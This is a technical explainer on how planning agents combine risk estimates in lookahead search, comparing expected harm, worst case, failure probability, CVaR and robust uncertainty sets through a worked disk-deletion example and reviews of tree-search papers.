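# How risk estimates propagate through lookahead search in planning agents

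## What a planner looks ahead at, and four ways to measure risk

A planning agent is a program that chooses its next action by predicting what might follow from each available action. Programs that play Go, some robots, and some software agents built on language models work this way. The agent uses a model of its surroundings to build a tree of possible futures. It estimates how good or bad the futures at the tips of the tree are, combines those estimates step by step back to the present, and takes the action with the best combined estimate.

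When some of those futures involve damage, the agent's choice can depend heavily on how it combines them. Suppose an action nearly always goes well but occasionally destroys something. Even with the same model of the world and the same probabilities, a planner that averages over outcomes may choose this action over a safe but slightly less rewarding alternative, while one that judges actions by their worst outcome will reject it.

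### States, actions and uncertain outcomes

Most work on such planners starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) describes an MDP as having four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward function that scores states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state, and solving an MDP normally means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, or the lowest expected total cost.

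*Risk-Aware Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, 2025) uses the example of a water pipe that is new, old or failed. In each period the operator can do nothing, repair the pipe or replace it, and each choice has a cost. If the operator does nothing, a new pipe may stay new, grow old or fail, each with a fixed probability. These states, choices, costs and probabilities define the decision problem, and the planner computes everything from them.

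From here on, the running example is a software agent that has to free disk space. It can delete a certain directory immediately. With probability 0.9 the directory is unused, and deleting it has a 1% chance of destroying data that somebody needs. With probability 0.1 the directory is in use, and that chance rises to 5%. Losing needed data counts as a harm of 100, and any other outcome counts as 0.

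The agent does not know which case it faces until it has acted, so in the tree the action "delete" leads first to a fork between "unused" and "in use", and each of those leads to a second fork between "data lost" and "nothing lost". (Strictly, an agent that cannot observe the full state needs a richer model, the partially observable MDP, but treating the hidden fact as a chance outcome is equivalent for a single choice that the agent makes before it learns anything new.) One of the rules below gives a very different answer because of these two layers of chance.

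### How a search turns futures into one number

A search tree alternates between points where the agent decides and points where chance decides. The ordinary way to combine estimates takes the average at the chance points and the best available value at the decision points:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The planner computes these values from the leaves of the tree, where the search stops, back to the root. At each leaf it uses an estimate of $V$ from another source, such as a hand-written scoring function or a trained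 network. The backup is the rule that combines the values below a point in the tree into one value at that point. The pair of equations above is the expected-value backup, a form of the Bellman equation.

Nobody can search the full tree on a large problem. With ten actions at each decision, five possible outcomes for each action and eight steps of lookahead, the tree has about 39 trillion leaves. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds only part of the tree, through repeated simulated runs. Browne and colleagues divide each run into four stages.

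1. Selection. The search starts at the root and moves down through the part of the tree it has already built, picking an action at each decision point, until it reaches a point with an action it has not yet tried.
2. Expansion. It adds a new point to the tree for that untried action.
3. Simulation. From the new point it plays the task out to the end, or to a fixed depth, with some simple default policy. In the plainest version the default policy picks actions at random.
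4. Backup. It carries the result of the run back up the path it came down, and at each point on the path it updates a count of visits and a running average of results.

The selection stage has to weigh actions that have done well so far against actions it has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed in 2006 what became the most popular answer, a rule known as UCT. At each decision point the search picks the action $j$ with the highest value of

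$$\bar X_j + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar X_j$ is the average result of action $j$ so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, $n_j$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $n$ is the number of visits to the decision point, and $C_p$ is a constant that sets the appetite for exploring. Suppose a point has had 100 visits, 80 of them to an action averaging 0.6 and 20 to an action averaging 0.5. With $C_p = 1/\sqrt 2$, the value Browne and colleagues give as standard for results on this scale, the scores are about 1.08 and 1.46, so the next run goes to the action with the lower average. As its visits mount, its bonus shrinks, and the search drifts back to whichever action really is better.

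MCTS approximates the maximum in the equation for $V(s)$ by averaging over every run through a decision point, including runs that tried poor actions to explore. This average approaches the maximum only because a growing share of runs takes the best action. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, in problems of finite length, the resulting error in the root estimate shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$ with the number of runs $n$, and that the chance of picking a wrong action at the root goes to zero.

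This procedure keeps only a count and an average, which are enough to recover the expected value but not the risk. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, illustrate the problem with two actions, one that returns 5 every time and one that returns 10 or 0 with equal chance. After enough runs, an ordinary MCTS planner stores an average of 5 for both. It has simulated the second action's bad outcome many times but kept no record of it beyond the average. A planner meant to account for bad outcomes has to store more than a mean or back up a different number in its place.

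### Why planners count harm apart from reward

The obvious way to make a planner careful is to subtract a fixed penalty per unit of harm from the reward and have the search maximise the result. This needs no new machinery and is sometimes good enough, but much of the research on safe planning and learning keeps reward and harm separate. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making this separation, called constrained reinforcement learning, the standard formalism for agents that must learn without doing damage. As OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement explains, the environment has a reward function for the agent to maximise and one or more cost functions for it to keep within limits.

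A mathematical result supports the second account. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward function can stand in for several objectives only if the combined objective amounts to a fixed weighted sum of the separate ones. "Get as much done as possible while keeping expected harm under a limit" is not a weighted sum, because the weight on harm would have to be zero below the limit, where a bit more or less harm doesn't change the ranking of two plans, and nonzero above it, where harm determines the ranking. No single reward function therefore ranks the plans correctly, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every plan meets or that no plan meets.

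That result concerns the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. Skalse and Abate argue that the full ranking matters because a search on a realistic problem seldom finds the best policy, and so has to choose sensibly among the inferior ones it does find. This seems right for tree search, which usually stops when time runs out. They concede that some reward function will always rank a given policy highest, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

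In practice, planners combine the two approaches. The planner in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) applies a penalty for harm when it selects actions, but it raises the penalty when its estimate of harm exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. It can do this only because it measures harm separately from benefit. Separate measurements also help an assessor, who can't tell from a single combined score of 7 whether a plan has little benefit and no danger or great benefit and considerable danger.

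The separate account usually has the same form as the one for reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the expected cumulative harm of a policy $\pi$ much like its value, with a cost function $c$ in place of the reward:

$$V_c^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the steps up to the horizon $H$. Harm has its own discount factor, $\gamma_c$, which a builder should set deliberately. At 0.95, an ordinary value for discounting reward, harm twenty steps ahead counts for only 36% of its size. The disk example uses no discounting.

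### Four measures of risk

The total harm of one complete run, $C$, is uncertain before the run and takes the value $c_i$ with probability $p_i$. A risk measure summarizes that distribution as a single number, and four such measures cover most of the literature on planning under risk.

Expected harm is the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\sum_i p_i c_i$$

Expected cost is easy to compute and fits the recursion above without changes. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) think it is popular in robotics more because of this convenience than because of any argument for it, at least where risk matters. They question whether a passenger would be glad to learn that a self-driving car does not crash on average. Designers can make the average more sensitive to disasters by inflating the cost of bad outcomes, but Majumdar and Pavone warn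 that this easily turns into adjusting the cost function by trial and error until the robot behaves as intended.

The worst case is the largest harm that has any chance of happening:

$$\max\{c_i : p_i>0\}$$

The worst-case measure ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million disaster counts as much as a likely one. Majumdar and Pavone observe that a car whose only aim was never to crash would stay in the garage. The measure also depends heavily on which outcomes the modeller includes, since adding one far-fetched outcome can change the answer completely.

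Failure probability needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable states. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, a paper on an MCTS planner for missions such as underwater exploration, divide states into safe states and failure states. They define the execution risk of a policy, given what has happened up to time $t$, as the chance of entering a failure state at any later time up to the horizon $n$:

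$$er(h_{0:t},\pi)=\Pr\big[\,s_i \text{ is a failure state for some } i \text{ from } t+1 \text{ to } n \,\big|\, h_{0:t},\pi\,\big]$$

Here $h_{0:t}$ is the history of states and actions so far. An upper limit on this quantity is a chance constraint. If failure ends the mission, as Ayton and Williams assume, failure probability equals expected harm when entering a failure state has a harm of 1 and everything else has a harm of 0.

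Without that assumption, the failure probability and the expected number of failures can differ. A plan that stays safe in 99 runs out of 100 and enters a failure state ten times in the remaining one has a failure probability of 0.01 but an expected number of failures of 0.1. Since the expected count is never lower than the probability, a limit on the count also enforces the same limit on the probability, but a limit on the probability does not enforce the same limit on the count. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that, for agents that must stay within a safe set of states, a suitable cost function can guarantee the limit on probability, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

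Failure probability suits events that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but it doesn't measure how severe a failure is. Majumdar and Pavone object that once a harm exceeds the threshold, making it ten times larger doesn't change the measure.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, comes from finance. CVaR at 10% is the average harm over the worst 10% of outcomes. The fraction of outcomes in this tail is written $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR equals expected harm, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst case. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines in 2014 to have banks assess market risk by CVaR instead of value-at-risk. Value-at-risk is the threshold where the tail begins, so it does not measure how bad outcomes get beyond that point. Safe learning methods often set a limit on CVaR. *A Survey of Safe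 Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of medical treatment policies, where limiting the CVaR of side effects guards against rare and severe reactions.

For a finite list of outcomes the calculation is short. Sort the harms from largest to smallest, so that $c_1\ge c_2\ge\dots$, and add up their probabilities in that order until the running total reaches $\alpha$. Call the outcome where this happens $k$, and write $P_{k-1}$ for the total probability of the outcomes before it. Then

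$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\sum_{i<k}p_i c_i+(\alpha-P_{k-1})\,c_k\Big)$$

This is the formula Trinh and colleagues use for rewards, reversed because the worst harms are the highest values. Suppose a plan causes harm 100 with probability 0.02, harm 30 with probability 0.05, harm 5 with probability 0.13, and none otherwise. The worst 10% of outcomes includes all of the 0.02 probability of harm 100, all of the 0.05 probability of harm 30, and 0.03 of the 0.13 probability of harm 5. The probability-weighted harms sum to $2 + 1.5 + 0.15 = 3.65$, and dividing by 0.1 gives a CVaR of 36.5. The plan's expected harm is 4.15 and its worst case is 100.

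The splitting of the third group is where code tends to go wrong. Introductions often describe CVaR as the average of all outcomes beyond a percentile, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give that version only for continuous distributions. On the list above, averaging every outcome of harm 5 or more gives 20.75, and averaging only those above 5 gives 50. Neither is the CVaR. A second formula, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state for income and which reads as follows for harm, avoids the problem:

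$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Setting $z = 5$ gives 36.5 again. CVaR is the threshold $z$ plus the scaled-up average excess over it.

Papers define CVaR differently. Here, the percentage is always the share of worst outcomes, and a higher CVaR is always worse. Some authors call our CVaR at 10% "CVaR at 90%", naming it after the share of outcomes left out. Others define CVaR for rewards, so a higher value is better. These include Trinh and colleagues, and Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*.

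### One action, four answers

A risk measure on a scale of harm can be read as the size of a deposit. Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that, before a robot goes out, makes its owner deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the damage. A risk-neutral agency asks for the expected cost, and a very cautious one asks for the worst-case cost. Economists use a closely related idea, the certainty equivalent, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe as the sure amount that is worth the same to the decision maker as the gamble. This reading works for a planner because the risk of a harm that is sure to happen equals the harm itself. If a rule assigns deletion a risk of 14, a planner using the rule would accept any sure harm below 14 to avoid deleting, and would delete rather than accept a sure harm above 14.

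For the disk agent the results are these.

| Rule for combining harms | Number for "delete at once" | Choice if the alternative has a certain harm of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 1.4 | Delete |
| CVaR at 10%, over the whole run | 14 | Delete |
| CVaR at 10%, at every step | 50 | Take the alternative |
| Worst case | 100 | Take the alternative |

CVaR appears twice because a planner can apply it once to the total harm of complete runs, or at each layer of the tree to the CVaR values from the layer below. Expected harm is the same either way, since a correctly weighted average of averages is the overall average. Hau and colleagues point out that most risk measures of a whole run lack that property. In the disk example, the gap between 14 and 50 comes entirely from the two layers of chance, "in use or not" and then "lost or not".

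The table omits failure probability because it isn't an amount of harm. Deletion loses data in 1.4% of runs, so a chance constraint of 2% permits it and one of 1% forbids it. Neither constraint accounts for an alternative that is certain to cause a harm of 20. If the lost data were worth 10,000 instead of 100, all four numbers in the table would grow a hundredfold, but the failure probability would still be 1.4%.

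The tail size matters as well. Over the whole run, CVaR at 5% would be 28, enough to reverse the choice in the second row. At any tail of 1.4% or less, it would be 100, the same as the worst case. All of these planners use the same tree and probabilities, so their choices differ only because of the rule. Errors in the probabilities are a separate problem that no choice of rule removes.

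## Backing up the average and the worst case

A planner can apply the worst case one layer of the tree at a time without changing the answer, just as it can with expected harm, because the largest of the largest harms is the largest overall. For expected harm the recursion is

$$Q_c(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[c(s,a,s')+V_c(s')\big]$$

and for the worst case it is

$$W_c(s,a)=\max_{s':\,p(s'\mid s,a)>0}\big[c(s,a,s')+W_c(s')\big]$$

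Here $c(s,a,s')$ is the harm done in the step from $s$ to $s'$. $V_c(s')$ is the expected harm still to come after reaching $s'$, and $W_c(s')$ is the largest harm that could still come.

In the disk example, both calculations start at the two lower forks. Deletion has an expected harm of $0.01\times100=1$ if the directory is unused and $0.05\times100=5$ if it is in use. The expected harm at the upper fork is therefore $0.9\times1+0.1\times5=1.4$. Each lower fork has a possible outcome with harm 100, so the worst-case harm is 100 at both lower forks and at the upper fork.

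The worst case ignores probabilities, so if better data backups cut both loss rates a thousandfold, the expected harm would fall to 0.0014 but the worst case would stay at 100. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents this as an advantage, since a worst-case planner only has to learn which states can follow which. But a planner that learns from samples has trouble telling rare outcomes from impossible ones, and it underestimates the harm whenever it misses a rare one.

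### What a penalty on harm lets through

The average backup is also the one that most planners use when they fold harm into reward, subtracting a fixed penalty weight $w$ per unit of harm. Suppose freeing the disk is worth a reward of $g$ and doing nothing scores 0. The agent then deletes whenever $g$ exceeds $1.4w$. More generally, it accepts any chance of losing the data below

$$\frac{g}{100\,w}$$

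With $w=1$, a gain of 2 offsets a 2% chance of losing the data, and a gain of 50 offsets a 50% chance. If the gain is above 100, the agent will take an action that is certain to destroy the data. Rare disasters have especially little effect on the score. A harm of 10,000 with a chance of one in 100,000 lowers it by only 0.1.

None of this is a mistake if the designer really would trade harm for gain at that rate, but often the designer has never worked out the rate. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) checks a reward function by finding the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score equally. Of the nine published reward functions with enough detail for the calculation, seven gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway through than to not driving at all. Even the strictest of the nine would have permitted a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often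 as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

The same arithmetic works on the planner in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), which has a penalty of $1000\,(v^2+0.5)$ for a collision at speed $v$ and a penalty of 4 for a lane change. At the top speed of 6 metres per second, the collision penalty is 36,500, so the planner would accept an extra collision risk of about 1 in 9,000 to avoid one lane change. An assessor can quickly calculate this trade-off, though people can disagree about whether it is sensible. The paper also shows an advantage of averaging. Because the average is linear, the planner can learn the value of efficient driving and the expected collision penalty separately and add them afterwards.

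The designer can just raise the weight if the requirement is never to fail and some course of action meets it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that a high enough penalty then keeps an optimal controller safe. *ROSARL* (2023) ties the smallest sufficient penalty to the size of the problem and to how much control the agent has over where it ends up.

If the requirement allows some harm, there may be no weight that works. Take three plans and a limit of 1 on expected harm:

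| Plan | Reward | Expected harm | Score at weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | $0$ |
| B | 4 | 1 | $4-w$ |
| C | 10 | 2 | $10-2w$ |

Plan B is the best plan within the limit. It beats A only if $w$ is below 4, and it beats C only if $w$ is above 6, so the planner never picks it. As $w$ rises past 5, the planner switches from C, which breaks the limit, to A, which achieves nothing. *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020) warns of this abrupt switching in planners that put risk into the reward.

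Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the general reason in *Position*, a paper about training neural networks. A fixed weighted sum can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, and B lies inside it. They also raise an objection about accountability that I think applies at least as strongly to planners. Relaxing a stated limit is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences. The next section covers one remedy, which is to let the search adjust the penalty weight on harm as it runs.

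### Averaging over outcomes and averaging over actions

Averaging over chance outcomes is correct for expected harm, but averaging over the agent's own actions, as ordinary MCTS does at its decision points, generally is not.

Suppose the search has visited a decision point 100 times. On 90 visits it tried a harmless action, and on the other 10 it tried an action that fails half the time. There are three obvious ways to back up a failure probability from this point.

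| Backup over actions | Calculation | Failure probability | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit-weighted | $(90\times0+10\times0.5)/100$ | 5% | the agent will choose at random, in the same proportions as the search |
| Best-case | $\min(0,\,0.5)$ | 0% | the agent will choose the safer action |
| Worst-case | $\max(0,\,0.5)$ | 50% | an opponent will choose, or the agent will choose the riskier action |

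The risk is 0% for an agent that will choose well when it gets there. The 5% comes from the search's exploration, and it can change a decision higher in the tree. If the alternative at the root is a plan with a 3% risk, the visit-weighted planner chooses that plan over a branch that needn't involve any risk.

When a planner tracks reward and harm separately, the action it chooses may not be the least harmful one. If the action that fails half the time also has the higher reward, and the agent picks actions by reward, the correct failure risk to back up is 50%. The safe general rule is to back up the harm of the action that the agent's own selection rule would pick at that point. When it backs up reward, Ayton and Williams's planner averages over sampled outcomes and takes the maximum over actions.

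The visit-weighted error fades as the search goes on. The best-case backup, by contrast, picks out lucky estimates. Say ten actions each fail 10% of the time and the search has tried each of them ten times. The chance that at least one shows no failures is 98.6%, in which case the backup returns 0%. In *HAVER*, Nguyen, Barrett and Jun (2024) study the equivalent problem for rewards, where the largest sample average tends to be too high. Their estimator first picks an action that looks good even after a deduction for having few samples. It then averages that action's estimate with those of any actions that are statistically indistinguishable from it, leaving out actions with far fewer samples. In the example with 90 and 10 visits, it would leave out the second action and return 0%.

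Another compromise is the power mean, which *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) introduced as a backup for MCTS:

$$\hat V(s)=\Big(\sum_a\frac{n_a}{n}\,\hat Q(s,a)^m\Big)^{1/m}$$

At $m=1$ this is the visit-weighted average, and it approaches the value of the best action as $m$ grows. If we score the two actions by their chance of success, 1 and 0.5, the implied failure probability is 5% at $m=1$, 3.8% at $m=2$ and 1.0% at $m=10$. The later paper *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) proves convergence for any finite $m$, though the bound on the error shrinks more slowly when $m$ is large.

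Applying this formula directly to harm estimates has the opposite of its intended effect, because the power mean gives more weight to large values, which are now the bad ones. For failure probabilities of 0 and 0.5, it gives 15.8% at $m=2$ and 39.7% at $m=10$. The planner should apply the power mean to a quantity where higher is better, then convert the result to a harm estimate.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

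Papers use "worst case" for three different calculations, and on the same tree they can disagree by a factor of twenty or more.

One is the worst outcome of a known model, as in the recursion for $W_c$, where the planner trusts its list of outcomes.

Another rule is to assume that an opponent makes the best reply. Suppose an opponent can put the directory into use just before the agent deletes it. The opponent now controls the upper fork and picks "in use", but chance still decides whether the data survive, so the backed-up harm is 5. This is the minimax rule used in chess programs, with chance points added. The opponent doesn't have to be real. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds a tree with layers for the agent, an adversary and chance, where the adversary is a device for shifting the probabilities against the agent.

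The third meaning is the worst model in a set of plausible ones. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with such a set, known as an uncertainty set. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversary, by custom named "nature", picks the probabilities from the set. The backup becomes

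$$Q_c(s,a)=\max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[c(s,a,s')+V_c(s')\big]$$

where $\mathcal U(s,a)$ contains every distribution over next states that the planner considers plausible after action $a$ in state $s$. If the set holds one model, this is the average backup. If it holds every distribution over the possible outcomes, this is the worst-outcome backup. Everything between is a matter of how large the set is.

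For the disk agent, suppose the evidence only shows that the directory has a 5% to 30% chance of being in use, and that the loss rate is between 0.5% and 2% for unused directories and between 3% and 10% for directories in use. The worst plausible model uses the top of each range, which gives an overall loss rate of $0.7\times2+0.3\times10=4.4$ percent.

| Meaning | Harm of "delete at once" |
|---|---|
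| Average under the best-guess model | 1.4 |
| Worst plausible model | 4.4 |
| Opponent controls whether the directory is in use | 5 |
| Worst outcome | 100 |

If the alternative to deleting has a certain harm of 20, only a planner using the last row would choose it. An assessor who reads that a planner "optimises the worst case" therefore has to find out which calculation it performs. A paper's definitions don't always make this clear. *Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines its cautious values as a minimum over models, but the backup in its risk-averse tree search puts all the probability on the worst reachable next state, which makes it a worst-outcome planner.

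### Where over-caution comes from

The worst-outcome rule can be so cautious that a self-driving car would never leave its garage, but it can also fail to make an agent cautious at all. If waiting might let the disk fill up and corrupt the same data, then deleting and waiting both back up 100, the same value as an action that destroys the data nine times in ten.

Uncertainty sets avoid such ties but overstate risk in another way, by treating each part of the model separately. The 4.4 above assumed that all three probabilities take their worst values at once. Suppose old records also show that no more than 2.5% of such deletions lost data overall. The worst model that fits all the evidence then gives 2.5, but the backup can't use this overall limit because it links probabilities at different points of the tree.

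Sets without such ties are called "rectangular". Grand-Clément (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that rectangular sets are in general the only ones a step-by-step backup can handle. To use the backup, a planner therefore has to drop the ties. Massas and Indelman (2026) point out in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* that dropping them enlarges the set, which can only make the estimate more pessimistic.

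A small example in Grand-Clément (2026), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that the loss can be total. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, after which the agent returns to the start. The agent doesn't know which action is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing at random gives an expected return of 2.37, while trying one action at random and then sticking with the good one guarantees an expected return of 4.29. Making the uncertainty set rectangular lets the outcomes of the two actions vary independently, which discards the fact that made learning worthwhile, that one of the actions is good. In the worst case, both actions then lead to the bad state and the guaranteed return is 0.

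Small allowances for error at each step also add up with depth, and can rule out any long plan. A 20-step plan with a 0.1% chance of failure at each step has about a 2% chance of failing overall. If the worst-case backup allows for one more percentage point of risk at every step, its estimate rises to nearly 20%.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) shows how much the shape of the uncertainty set matters in practice by evaluating the same policy under two kinds of set. When a few shared factors drive all the transitions, the worst-case reward is 50.26, 41.74 or 35.63, depending on the amount of uncertainty. When the set treats each state separately, the corresponding figures are 45.75, 37.37 and 31.51. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) instead trains an agent against many adversaries and optimises the average over the worst $k$ of them, an objective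 similar to CVaR, so that no single far-fetched adversary determines the policy.

### Why the worst sampled outcome keeps rising

A planner that estimates the worst case from simulated runs meets a further problem. The largest harm in the sample can go up with each new run, but it can never come down. If the chance that one run stays at or below some level $\tau$ is $F(\tau)$, the chance that the worst of $n$ independent runs exceeds it is

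$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

For the disk agent, each run loses data with probability 0.014. The expected value of the worst sampled harm is 13 after 10 runs, 51 after 50, 76 after 100 and 98.5 after 300, although the danger is the same throughout. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the formula appropriately, to forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ future queries will be unusually likely to draw a harmful answer from a language model. That chance does grow with the number of queries, whereas in a tree search $n$ reflects how the search happened to distribute its runs.

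This matters because MCTS samples actions unevenly by design. Suppose two actions are both as risky as deletion, but one has had 300 runs and the other 10. The first will almost certainly show a worst case of 100, while the second has an 87% chance of showing 0. A planner that compares these numbers will usually favor the action with fewer runs.

If the model can list its outcomes, the planner should take the maximum harm over the full list rather than over the sample. For expected harm, Massas and Indelman also account for outcomes that the search hasn't reached. They don't scale the probabilities in the partial tree up to sum to 1, and they bound what the missing probability could contribute. Suppose the disk agent has sampled everything except "in use and lost", which has a probability of 0.005. The sampled part of the tree contributes 0.9 and the missing part can add at most $0.005\times100=0.5$,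 so the expected harm is between 0.9 and 1.4. Massas and Indelman prove bounds of this kind for uncertainty sets as well, and the bounds tighten as the tree grows. This method doesn't help with the worst-outcome rule, because any missing outcome could have a harm of 100.

### A robust tree search and its results

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, ran a minimax tree search against the worst way in which the environment might change over time, and Luo and colleagues carried the idea over to MCTS. The fullest treatment of uncertainty sets inside MCTS so far is by Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*. Their planner, Robust-Power-UCT, draws its runs from an ordinary simulator and counts how often each next state follows each action. The counts give an estimated distribution $\hat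 p_{s,a}$. In reward terms, the backup for an action is

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat R^{\text{rob}}_{s,a}+\gamma\min_{p\,:\,D(p,\,\hat p_{s,a})\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat V(s')$$

where $\hat R^{\text{rob}}_{s,a}$ is the lowest expected reward within a similar set for rewards. At decision points the planner uses the power mean. It therefore assumes the worst about the model and something near the best about its own later choices, which is the right way round for an agent that will choose well.

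The radius $\rho$ sets how far the worst-case distribution may be from the estimate, and $D$ is the distance measure. Dam and colleagues tested three choices of $D$. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The chi-squared distance squares the differences and divides them by the estimated probabilities, so adding probability to rare outcomes counts heavily. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. The extra minimisation adds little computation, since with $S$ states it takes on the order of $S\log S$ operations, against $S$ for an ordinary average. But it runs over the full state space, and Massas and Indelman identify this as the obstacle to using the method on large problems.

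Dam and colleagues prove that the error of the expected root estimate shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of runs $n$, so quadrupling the runs halves the bound. The non-robust planner they started from has the same rate. They could not work out how the constant in the bound depends on the number of states and actions or on the depth. The estimate converges to the robust value of a tree cut off at a fixed depth, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the real world lies inside the set.

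Their experiments use a radius of 0.5 and 100 random seeds. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it, and with some probability it slips, so that a random move replaces the one it chose. The planner works with one slip probability and then acts in a world that may have another. These are some of the success rates, in per cent, after 4,000 runs per decision:

| Planner | Model 0.3, world 0.1 | Model 0.3, world 0.3 | Model 0, world 0.3 | Model 0, world 0.5 |
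|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 | 10 | 71 | 34 |
| Total variation | 18 | 12 | 71 | 39 |
| Chi-squared | 55 | 35 | 62 | 33 |
| Wasserstein | 58 | 32 | 72 | 45 |

Robust planning does better in the first two columns, probably mostly because of how well the different backups work when the search is too short. In the second column, the standard planner has the correct model and succeeds 10% of the time. In the third, it wrongly believes that the ice isn't slippery, and in the same world it succeeds 71% of the time. Since it does seven times better with the false model, it has not searched the correct one properly. Dam and colleagues suggest that planning for uncertainty helps even when the model is right, possibly because it encourages more reliable decisions, but I doubt that this is the main explanation.

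The last column is a better test because the standard planner works reasonably well there and its model is badly wrong. The Wasserstein version gains 11 points, total variation gains 5 and chi-squared loses 1. Only the Wasserstein set shows a real benefit, and it is much smaller than the one in the headline comparison.

The same doubt applies to their gambling problem, in which an agent with 5 units must reach 10 before going broke. When the standard planner assumes a win probability of 0.5 or more, it bets everything at once and does badly if the true odds are worse. The robust planners make smaller bets. But at a win probability of 0.6, a single bet succeeds 60% of the time, while betting one unit at a time succeeds 88% of the time. Small bets are better even under the standard planner's own model, so robustness isn't needed to explain the robust planners' better results.

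The tests of the radius are more informative. With a planned win probability of 0.6, radii of 0.1 and 0.3 did better when the true odds were as good as planned or better, and radii of 0.7 and 0.9 did better when the true odds were worse. But a radius chosen for one distance doesn't carry over to another, and 0.5 is very large for total variation. In the disk example, it would let nature move half the probability at each fork, raising the harm of deletion from 1.4 to 53.4. Dam and colleagues call their framework overly conservative and list less conservative versions as future work.

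### When planning for the worst makes sense

The usual defence of averaging is that gains and losses even out over many decisions, which holds only if no single loss ends the series. An agent that destroys the only copy of something can't make up for it by deleting other things correctly. The case for caution is strongest where the harm is irreversible and a reversible action would have been only slightly worse.

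The case for backing up the worst case is stronger when nobody has good grounds for the probabilities. Suppose the disk agent has recorded 100 deletions and no losses. An average backup that uses the observed rate puts the expected harm at 0. But a true loss rate of almost 3% would produce that record one time in twenty, so a planner that uses the top of a 95% confidence range puts the harm at about 3. Grand-Clément describes this way of building the set, with a radius for each transition that depends on how often it appears in the data. The planner then becomes less cautious as evidence comes in, which a fixed radius of 0.5 doesn't allow.

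Cohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extends the argument to harms that the designers haven't thought of. The paper defines an idealised agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world models and may hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. Given an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic version will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before, and nobody has to list the bad events in advance. In the limit, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The result applies to an agent with unlimited computing power and isn't a method for tree search, where an outcome missing from every model in the set still has no effect on the value estimate.

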